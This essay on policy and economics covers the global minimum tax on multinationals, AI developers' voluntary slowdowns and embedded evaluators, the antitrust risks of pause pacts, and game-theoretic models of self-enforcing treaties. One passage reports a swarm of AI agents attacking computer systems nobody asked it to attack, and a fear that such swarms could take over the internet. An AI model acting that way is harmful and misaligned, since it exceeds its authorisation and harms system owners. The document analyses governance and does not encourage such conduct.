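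The groups above the threshold started to pay higher effective tax rates, but the study found no statistically significant reduction in their investment or employment in the first year. Thomas reported for Reuters in July 2026 that the estimated revenue was $90–124 billion, or 2.4–3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts.

This evidence is encouraging, but it covers only a single year, and companies take longer than that to plan and build a data centre. The method is also most reliable for groups with revenue near €750 million. Amazon and Google are hundreds of times larger and may respond differently. The results also don't suggest that a country could safely raise its tax alone, because the minimum tax was designed to apply to companies wherever they moved.

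The revenue was well below the OECD's projection. *The Global Minimum Tax and the Taxation of MNE Profit* (2024) forecast that the tax would raise an extra $155–192 billion a year, or 6.5–8.1% of corporate tax receipts, and cut shifted profits by about half. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points* attributes the shortfall to old data that overstated profit shifting, exemptions missing from the models, and an assumption that nearly every country would take part. It counts only about 55 of the original 140 jurisdictions that have started to apply the rules, while Thomas counts more than 60.

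Part of the shortfall may be temporary, since the first-year figure cannot include the effect of later adopters. The OECD (2026) now estimates that the tax will eventually raise corporate tax revenue by 3.2–5.4%, reduce profit shifting by 23–45%, and shrink the differences between countries' effective tax rates by 19–25%. These are again model results, and if the last estimate is right, most of the difference that companies can exploit will remain. Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes companies already restructuring to reduce what they owe.

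### A lower minimum for data centres

The minimum tax applies more fully to profits that exist only on paper than to profits from real equipment. The rules exempt profit equal to a percentage of a group's payroll and physical assets in each country. In January 2026 the countries in the agreement also agreed to treat tax incentives linked to spending or production more generously. Both provisions favour data centres because they contain a lot of expensive equipment.

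Suppose a data centre has equipment worth €1 billion that loses €200 million in value each year, and makes a profit of €100 million after that loss. The host country taxes profit at 15% but grants an investment credit of €11 million, so the company pays €4 million. If the exemption is 5% of the equipment's value, €50 million of profit is exempt from the top-up. Under the original rules, an ordinary investment credit reduced the tax a company was counted as having paid. The company's tax rate would therefore have been 4%, which is 11 percentage points below the minimum, and it would have owed another €5.5 million on the remaining €50 million.

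Under the new rules, the company can count the credit as if it were tax paid. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* puts the limit at 5.5% of payroll or of the annual loss in value of physical assets, whichever is higher. Here the limit is €11 million. The company has paid only 4%, but its official tax rate is now 15%, so it owes no top-up. A subsidiary that held only the rights to an AI model would have no equipment to support such a credit and would still pay 15%. The agreement therefore limits competition for reported profits much more than competition for data centres.

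### The exemption for American groups

The January 2026 package also exempts groups with an American parent from the second and third rules in the table, for financial years starting in 2026 or later. This exemption matters a great deal for AI because the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are all American.

American groups still have to pay a domestic top-up tax where the host country has one. But if the haven in the earlier example has none, an American group pays it only €5 million, while its German competitor pays €15 million in total. A haven that doesn't adopt the tax can therefore offer American companies an advantage again. Wolters Kluwer notes that some countries now have less reason to adopt a domestic minimum tax.

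The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, which recovers part of the difference. Milin and Georges put its rate at 12.6–14% in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*. More importantly, the US tax applies to a company's foreign profits as a whole, whereas the global minimum tax applies to its profits in each country separately.

In an example by Milin and Georges, a company makes $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in the first and nothing in the second. Under a country-by-country minimum of 15%, it owes another $15 for the second country. Under a 15% minimum on its combined profit, the total due is $30, so it owes only another $10. If it had paid $30 in the first country, it would owe nothing more under the combined minimum, and its profit in the second country would remain untaxed.

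The exemption applies only if the United States keeps a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax of at least 15% on the profits that large companies report in their accounts. Its tax system must also create no material risk that these companies' effective rates will fall below 15%. Milin and Georges doubt that the US system meets this last condition after recent tax cuts. The countries in the agreement have promised to review the arrangement by 2029 and correct it if it causes substantial problems. Other countries can apply for the same treatment, and Wolters Kluwer expects that China, India and Brazil may want it.

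Milin and Georges still prefer the compromise to a collapse of the agreement or the retaliation that American politicians had threatened. They want Congress to bring US rules up to the global standard. Clausing also proposes closer alignment with international efforts in *The future of US international corporate tax reform* (2026). Another route is a United Nations tax agreement. In *Biggest winners of UN move to make profit shifting obsolete oppose it* (2026), the Tax Justice Network claims that $394 billion is at stake and criticises the European Union and the United Kingdom for resisting the agreement.

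### A progressive tax on the largest companies

The Windfall Trust, which works on sharing the gains from AI, wants to turn the global minimum tax into the top bracket of a progressive corporate tax. Countries would keep setting their own rates for ordinary companies, while the most profitable multinationals would pay a higher rate everywhere. An AI company with $100 billion in profit might pay 30% or more, compared with 20% for a small business. The minimum could rise from 15% to perhaps 25%, which the Windfall Trust roughly estimates would raise at least another $400 billion a year.

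The proposal would also change which countries receive the money. Google pays over 80% of its corporate tax in the United States, although it makes less than half of its sales there. An existing plan, Pillar One, would let countries tax a quarter of a large multinational's profits above a 10% margin, divided according to where its customers are. If an AI company had sales of €100 billion and profits of €40 billion, countries would share the right to tax €7.5 billion. A country with a tenth of the sales could tax €750 million. The Windfall Trust would raise the share from a quarter to as much as half. Pillar One has stalled, mainly because of American objections, though Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reports that governments have asked the OECD for a plan to continue work on the issue.

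In the growth example, a higher minimum tax rate would slow the haven's growth. With a 25% minimum, the haven would need about 123 years to overtake countries that charge 40%, compared with 75 years with a 15% minimum. But a higher minimum would also make staying out of the agreement more profitable wherever enforcement failed, because a company could save up to €25 on every €100 of profit instead of €15.

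The Windfall Trust acknowledges that corporate taxes can distort investment and that large companies might split up to stay in lower brackets, but argues that careful design could limit both problems. Counting a whole corporate group together, as the €750 million threshold already does, would stop a company from reaching a lower bracket by dividing its profits among subsidiaries, though its owners could still break the group into separate companies.

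The Windfall Trust's claim that the tax would fall mainly on rents is also doubtful. A company that earns 10% on $1 trillion of capital makes $100 billion and would face the top rate, even if 10% is no more than its investors require. A company that earns 60% on $1 billion makes $600 million and might pay the ordinary rate, although much of its profit is probably rent. To target rents, the higher bracket would have to depend on the return on capital rather than the amount of profit.

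The revenue estimate looks optimistic too. It builds on the projection for the 15% minimum tax, whose first-year revenue fell well short of that projection. It would also require the largest American companies to take part, so the United States would have to give up their exemption and let other countries tax more of their profits. The Windfall Trust replies that its plan is for the long term and that crises can make unlikely policies possible, citing the Bretton Woods monetary system, which emerged from the Second World War, and the cash payments governments made during the pandemic. However, the United States supported the change in both cases.

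## What happened when AI companies tried to hold back

An AI company can slow its own work whenever it chooses, without the government action that a tax requires. Since 2023, campaigners, employees and eventually chief executives have called on AI developers to slow down. No leading developer has unilaterally stopped building more capable models. Some have delayed particular models or given outside evaluators access, but they have usually made larger steps depend on what their rivals do.

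### From the pause letter to a conditional promise

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was not binding, and no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each laboratory kept going because it could not trust the others to pause too. If distrust was the only obstacle, reliable inspections could have removed it.

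Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught developers little about those dangers. If he is right, even a pause that every laboratory observed would have achieved little, and inspections would not have helped.

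Anthropic made a firmer commitment later in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. It promised not to train models above certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. But it could also rewrite those rules, and it did so in February 2026. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

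This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a frontrunner with a clear lead can pause. But if two developers with such a policy were level, neither would consider itself ahead and both could carry on.

In June 2026 Anthropic argued against pausing alone in an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors. By May, its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever carried on, and that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers caught up as a result.

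Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A player in an assurance game would have those preferences. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same thing, because it would gain if its rivals believed it and stopped. The statement would be stronger evidence of Anthropic's preferences if the company had accepted a penalty for not following through.

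### The September call to slow down

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

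Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who check its safety practices and report incidents. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. He thought several levels of agreement with China were possible.

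Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow development. Evaluators can help check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but the limits on pace were in the second and third steps, which depended on rivals and governments.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. The access Amodei had in mind included desks, badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI replied "Dario is right", but his reply did not commit his company to anything. Anthropic is also a major customer for Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026).

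By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but their independence is in doubt. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they face heavy fines if they refuse. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they work with to end up applying for jobs at the company, while evaluators on similar pay would depend on money from people invested in Anthropic. He likens the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

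There is some evidence that invited evaluators will publish significant findings. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and reported that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic was itself warning that AI progress had accelerated, so publishing this finding did little to test METR's independence. A finding that Anthropic had broken one of its own commitments would be a harder test.

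### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

Reuters (2026) reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

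A common deadline removes one reason to delay, because no company has to bear the expense while its competitors wait. Companies can see fairly easily whether a rival has hired an auditor. But hiring one costs far less than postponing a model, so meeting these deadlines would be little evidence that the companies would also accept a limit on how fast they develop AI. The commitments are not law, although the president could put pressure on a company that broke them.

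### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced a more costly step on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human intentions) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

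Anthropic's decision did not depend on rivals, and it went further than OpenAI had in August, when OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, then its newest model, because of cybersecurity concerns. Victims and regulators might hold a company responsible if its model could carry out cyberattacks, so the company has a private reason to be careful. Anthropic also gains from keeping its weights safe, but better alignment would benefit many people outside the company.

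Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay is modest compared with the recent acceleration. A developer that works twice as fast as a year ago and loses six weeks still makes as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks as it would have in 92 weeks at the old speed. The delay also applies only to pretraining. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reports that Anthropic's other research continues and that the company is moving technical staff into safety work.

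Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, the waits would total eight weeks, but researchers could use the previous model in the meantime.

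A stricter rule, proposed by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, circulated in June. The laboratory with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else should have access to it (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard does not want to slow AI down, and he offered the rule as a test of whether those who say they do are serious. He claimed that the frontier would by definition stop advancing, but a rival could use the best model to build a better one. The rule would then apply to that rival, and companies could keep overtaking one another while capabilities rose. It would therefore limit any one company's advantage more reliably than it would limit the pace of AI progress.

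In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley offers a reason why a company that fears a catastrophe would delay for six weeks but refuse to stop. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the most advanced AI, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

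The same numbers can justify a short delay. Suppose Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, so that the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If a delay reduces its chance of being first to 45%, Anthropic breaks even if the delay also raises the chance of a good outcome when it is first from 80% to about 82%. If the delay reduces its chance of being first to 30%, the chance of a good outcome when it is first has to reach 93%. If its chance of being first falls below 25%, even perfect safety would not make up for the greater chance that another company is first.

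This reasoning depends on Anthropic actually being the more careful developer. Felstead observes that every laboratory might believe this about itself and therefore carry on. If two companies both use the 80% and 60% figures, at least one of them is wrong, but each has a seemingly responsible reason to race.

### The cost of slowing down

Computing contracts make it expensive to leave chips idle. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon roughly $231 billion. If it paid this in equal monthly instalments from December 2026 to the end of each contract, it would owe about $3.5 billion over a six-week delay. The delay probably costs much less than that, because Anthropic can use the same chips to serve customers or do safety research. A complete halt would leave fewer uses for them.

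Expectations of growth add to the pressure. In the blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a supporter of pacing worries that the two leading companies have to justify their valuations and pay off debts. Karpf said in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Two months later, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. OpenAI said it would not list in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Companies postpone listings for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI gave something up for safety.

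New shareholders have little direct power over Anthropic's pace, because its founders' company can outvote them. They can still sell their shares, which would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock. They have shown no sign so far of objecting to the delay. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the shares rose 15.9% on the day Anthropic announced it.

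A single day's share price does not prove that investors rewarded restraint. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and other news could have moved them. Investors might also have taken the delay as a sign that Anthropic was far enough ahead to wait. A better test would compare Anthropic's share price with those of other technology companies on the same day, and again after any extension of the delay.

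### Restraint as a way to compete

Amodei thinks some restraint benefits the company that practices it, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts recruits, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this happens almost without fail once a few recruits have spoken up, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

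In the game, reputation is a private benefit from holding back. An owner in the first prisoner's dilemma example lost 2 by holding back alone. If holding back also attracted customers and staff worth more than 2, the owner would do best to hold back whatever the other owner did.

A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but Amodei admits that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's own practices inadequate, in which case the safety improvements would not justify the faster race. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei concedes.

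Concern for its reputation probably gives a company more reason to admit evaluators or publish risk reports than to slow down. A company can admit evaluators and publish reports while still offering customers the most capable model, but if it slows down for long enough, it has a worse model to sell. The recruits and customers who care most about safety might stay, but others would have a reason to leave.

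Withholding a finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, is an intermediate case. The developer gives up sales and prevents the public from misusing the model. But it may still use the model internally to build the next one, so it has not necessarily slowed down at all.

Announcements alone make it hard to tell which of these steps are more than marketing. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. A schedule written before the decision, with a start date in November, would help to answer this, as would records of how Anthropic used its chips during the delay. If it ran the same experiments and later made up the lost time, the delay would have been a small sacrifice with little benefit to safety.

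The decision in January could be more informative. If Anthropic has written down the standard of security and alignment it wants to reach, evaluators can check whether it starts training before meeting that standard. An extension that allowed a rival to release a better model first would be strong evidence of restraint, because Anthropic would bear a visible loss. Dearnaley already sees the transfer of researchers to safety work as a sacrifice, but to judge its size, outsiders would need to know how many people moved and for how long.

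Recruits' stated reasons for choosing an employer are less reliable. Mowshowitz notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, which could mislead other companies about how much those values matter in recruitment. The evidence would be stronger if people turned down better-paid offers, or if applications fell after Anthropic weakened a commitment in February 2026.

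OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with a race to the top. But public alarm was growing after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and the White House asked for similar steps within weeks. Rivals may have been responding to that pressure more than to Anthropic's example. Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it does not.

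### Why a pact among companies is fragile

If reputation is not enough to make one company slow down, several could agree to slow down together, but they would need every serious competitor to join. Olson described the same problem for firms that limit their output.

Chinese developers are the obvious outsiders. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but he says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American developers delayed for a year and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Americans would lose their lead. They would lose less of it if Chinese developers relied on learning from American models, because Chinese progress would then slow too. Amodei also wants export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers.

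Members of a pact could also cheat by announcing a pause and then training in secret, or by calling the training research. Felstead warns that each member would have a huge incentive to cheat, because a company that kept training while the others stopped could gain market power. A pact therefore needs inspections, a rule for when a pause begins and ends, and somebody to settle disputes.

Those features also increase the legal risk. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they normally condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification, because such agreements almost always serve to raise prices. If several developers promised not to build or release new models, a court could treat that as an agreement to limit output.

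Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The risk depends on what the developers promise each other.

| Version of the scheme | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
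| Voluntary | Nothing, as each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Through an auditor | Each signs a separate contract with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal pact | Each promises the others that it will pause | High, because a court could see a plain agreement to limit output |

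Inspections and penalties would make the formal pact more credible, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. The voluntary version carries the least legal risk, but companies could abandon it most easily.

Even if a court considered a justification, it might reject safety as one. The National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The US Supreme Court refused to treat competition itself as a danger. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause in AI development, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the prospect of years of litigation.

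### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In his September essay, Amodei said the government should help by mediating between the companies and granting a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

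On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek triple damages and an order to end the conduct (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The alleged harm is to paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

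The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their view, Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. A court may or may not agree with them, but the lawsuit shows that companies can be sued merely for discussing restraint in public.

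Altman is right that companies can do a great deal without an antitrust exemption. Each can admit evaluators, improve security or postpone its own model, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that even joint safety work has more legal room than the debate suggests. A joint limit on the pace of development is more difficult, because a company that worries about falling behind will want its rivals to commit before it does, and that commitment creates the legal risk.

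Proposed antitrust exemptions differ in how much they would allow. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks and Schiff to protect laboratories that share information about threats. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports another attempt to pass an exemption in Congress.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that uncertainty can deter even beneficial cooperation such as joint testing, so an exemption for sharing information would be useful. An article in Lawfare suggests basing new legislation on the existing exemption for companies that share cybersecurity information. But permission to share warnings would not by itself let companies agree on a slower pace. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators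 for a broad exemption to allow this, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The administration's "moat" is business slang for a barrier that protects a company from competitors. Critics from both ends of American politics share the suspicion. In Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questions the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks until Washington takes the lead. Zephyr Teachout's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026) describes the request as part of a wider attempt to escape existing law, along with demands for a special AI regulator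 and a ban on state rules.

Smaller competitors have a particular reason to worry about the leading companies' proposals. Mills reports the charge that these are partly designed to entrench the leaders, and cites Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, as a critic of the industry. If only the leaders had to slow down, Cohere would have a chance to catch up, but if everyone had to stop at their current level, or pay for the same tests and audits, the leaders would keep their advantage.

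Karpf makes a broader version of this argument. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. The February change to the Responsible Scaling Policy gives some support to the claim about revision. But Anthropic loses time in a close race by delaying, which counts against the claim that the proposals all benefit it. A proposal can also benefit the company that makes it and still reduce the risk for everyone, so the companies' motives don't determine whether an exemption would be good policy.

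They do affect who should write the rules. Karpf wants the government to set and enforce them. He cites Lina Khan, the former Federal Trade Commission chair, who argues that the agency could already do more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Felstead, who is more sympathetic to a coordinated pause, also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that regulators first explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it automatically.

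He prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. The law would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary pact, as long as they were within reach of American courts. Amodei moves in this direction in his November essay by calling for legislation on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits and pacing.

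## When an agreement gives its members reason to stay

A country's courts can enforce its laws on developers within their jurisdiction, but no court can make a state join a treaty or stay in one. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that members keep it out of self-interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used one model to study which countries join such treaties and another to study whether members keep their promises over time. In both models, the agreements achieve little when many countries share an environmental resource.

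Joining and complying need separate incentives. A state that never signs breaks no promise, and a state that signs can still cheat.

### Why the seventh country stays out

Suppose the seven firms in the automation example are seven countries that sell in one shared market, and each government judges an outcome by its owners' profits. The payoffs below come from putting the earlier values into the formulas of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Their paper does not include these payoffs or the conditions on patience and fines that follow from them.

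A country acting alone automates 65% of tasks. A group of *M* members that maximises its joint profit also counts the sales its members take from one another, so it automates less:

automation rate of members = 0.7 − 0.05*M*.

Outsiders stay at 65% whatever the members do.

| Members | Members automate | Profit, each member | Profit, each outsider | Profit of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
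| 2 | 60% | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.021 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.028 | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 45% | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 40% | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.066 |
| 7 | 35% | 0.061 | – | 0.091 |

A group lasts only if no member can earn more by leaving. A pair meets this condition, and a group of three just meets it, because the third member earns the same inside and outside. In groups of four or more, a member earns more by leaving. A group of three achieves only about 24% of the gain that all seven could have had, and most of that goes to the four outsiders, who each gain 0.015 while each member gains 0.005.

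Each member of an agreement that includes all seven would do much better by leaving. If one leaves, the other six relax their automation limit from 35% to 40% of tasks, which reduces the leaver's sales. But the leaver can now automate 65% of its own tasks, and it ends up with 0.091 instead of 0.061.

The gain from leaving a group of *M* is

0.00125 × (*M* − 1) × (*M* − 3).

The first number depends on how many sales each country takes from the others and how hard AI is to integrate. The limit of three depends on neither, and it would be the same with seventy countries as with seven. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) reports the same limit for identical countries that cut carbon emissions. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient one.

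Governments that also care about workers would automate less, but they would face the same limit. A government that gave a unit of workers' income 43% of the weight of a unit of profit would choose 35% automation on its own. Seven such governments acting together would want to reduce automation to 5%, and each would again gain 0.030 by leaving the agreement.

### Entry thresholds and side payments

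Many treaties have a minimum-participation clause, under which they take effect only once enough states have joined. If the agreement requires all seven countries to join, any one of them can block it by refusing. Each country earns 0.061 by joining and 0.016 by refusing, so it joins.

But if one country refuses anyway, the other six can earn 0.048 each by going ahead without it and only 0.016 by giving up, so they have good reason to drop the clause. A country that expects them to do so stays out and earns 0.091. With a lower threshold, countries negotiate to be left out, because outsiders earn more than members. At a threshold of five, each of the five members earns 0.036 and each of the two outsiders earns 0.066.

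The clause is more credible in an assurance game. If any single developer could cause a catastrophe, six countries might achieve nothing without the seventh, so their threat to give up would be credible.

Members could instead pay the last country to join. Its joining gains each of the other six about 0.014, or 0.083 in total, so they could pay it the 0.030 it needs and still be better off. But every member can make the same threat to leave. If all seven countries demand 0.091 each, their demands total 0.639, while full cooperation produces only 0.429.

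Nordhaus describes a further problem, which is that no division of the gains is stable if a majority can change the terms. Suppose three regions share 300 units equally. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but the third can then make one of them a better offer. He therefore leaves side payments out of his model, and suggests excusing the poorest countries from membership until their incomes rise.

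### Making outsiders pay

In the example, a penalty of at least 0.030 per period on any country outside the agreement would keep all seven countries in it. Six members could impose this penalty together by contributing 0.005 each. A small group could also grow this way, because a prospective fourth member would face a combined penalty of 0.015 from the other three and gain only about 0.004 by staying out.

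Members must also be willing to impose the penalty. Nordhaus distinguishes internal penalties, in which members punish a country by holding back less themselves, from external ones, which use another relationship, such as trade. Internal penalties hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep selling there.

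His proposed climate club combines a minimum carbon price for members with a uniform tariff on everything they import from outsiders. He tested it in a model of 15 regions. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the carbon prices he tried.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all regions join | Tariff needed |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 3% secures all the gains from cooperation |
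| $50 | 36% | 5% secures nearly all of them |
| $100 | 72% | Even 10% does not bring every region in |

The more an agreement requires of its members, the higher its tariff on outsiders has to be. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, cutting emissions costs so much that most regions prefer to pay the tariff, and with few members left to charge it, the penalty on each outsider is small. An agreement that required deep restraint in AI would have the same problem.

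In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other rich countries have joined a club with a $25 carbon price and the United States is deciding whether to join. It would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if the club had no tariff on outsiders, but gain $44.1 billion if the tariff were 4%. About 70% of the difference comes from the tariffs the United States would charge the remaining outsiders, and the rest from not having to pay tariffs itself. The gain from charging outsiders disappears once everyone has joined. The model also assumes that outsiders never retaliate, and a trade war would make the club much less attractive.

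A tariff aimed only at the carbon in imports would do less to persuade countries to join. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a tariff would barely affect emissions from its coal-fired power stations. A border charge on products made with AI would likewise miss AI that replaces workers serving domestic customers. The global minimum tax avoids this problem in corporate taxation because members can collect the tax that a haven leaves uncollected.

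### Why members would keep their promises

Once all seven countries have joined, one of them could secretly automate 65% of its tasks while the others keep to 35%. It would earn 0.106 per period instead of 0.061. Leaving openly would earn it 0.091, because the other six would then relax their own limits.

Suppose the others notice after *D* periods and everyone then goes back to 65% for good, which leaves the cheat with 0.016. Let δ (delta) be the weight a government gives to a payoff one period from now, compared with the same payoff today. Complying pays if

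0.061 ≥ 0.106 × (1 − δ^*D*) + 0.016 × δ^*D*,

which simplifies to

δ^*D* ≥ 0.5.

δ has to be at least 0.5 if the others notice after one period, and at least 0.84 if they notice after four.

δ depends on both a government's patience and the chance that the game continues. Most governments look patient enough. If the game were certain to continue, a government that discounts the future by 5% a year would comply even if cheating went unnoticed for 14 years. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody wins the race outright, the same government complies only if the others would notice cheating within about two and a half years. If the chance is 50%, they would have to notice in less than a year.

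Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that automation involves large costs that a firm cannot recover, so punishment cannot undo it.

The threat to end cooperation for good also has a weakness. Once a cheat is caught, each of the seven countries would earn 0.061 if they forgave it and started again, but only 0.016 if they carried out the threat. If everyone expects this renegotiation, the threat deters nobody. Barrett therefore requires the punishments in his second model to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members would still want to carry them out after someone had cheated.

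A shorter punishment is easier to believe. If countries suspend cooperation for two periods and then resume it, members that would be caught after one period comply as long as δ is at least 0.62. But all seven would still gain by skipping the punishment.

Another possible punishment is to make the cheat hold back alone for a while. In the two-owner example at the start, the injured owner would get 8 during the punishment, more than the 6 it gets from cooperation, so it would be willing to carry the punishment out. This doesn't work with seven countries. If the cheat kept to 35% and the other six went back to 65%, the cheat would earn −0.029, but each of the six would earn only 0.031, about half what it would get by forgiving the cheat at once.

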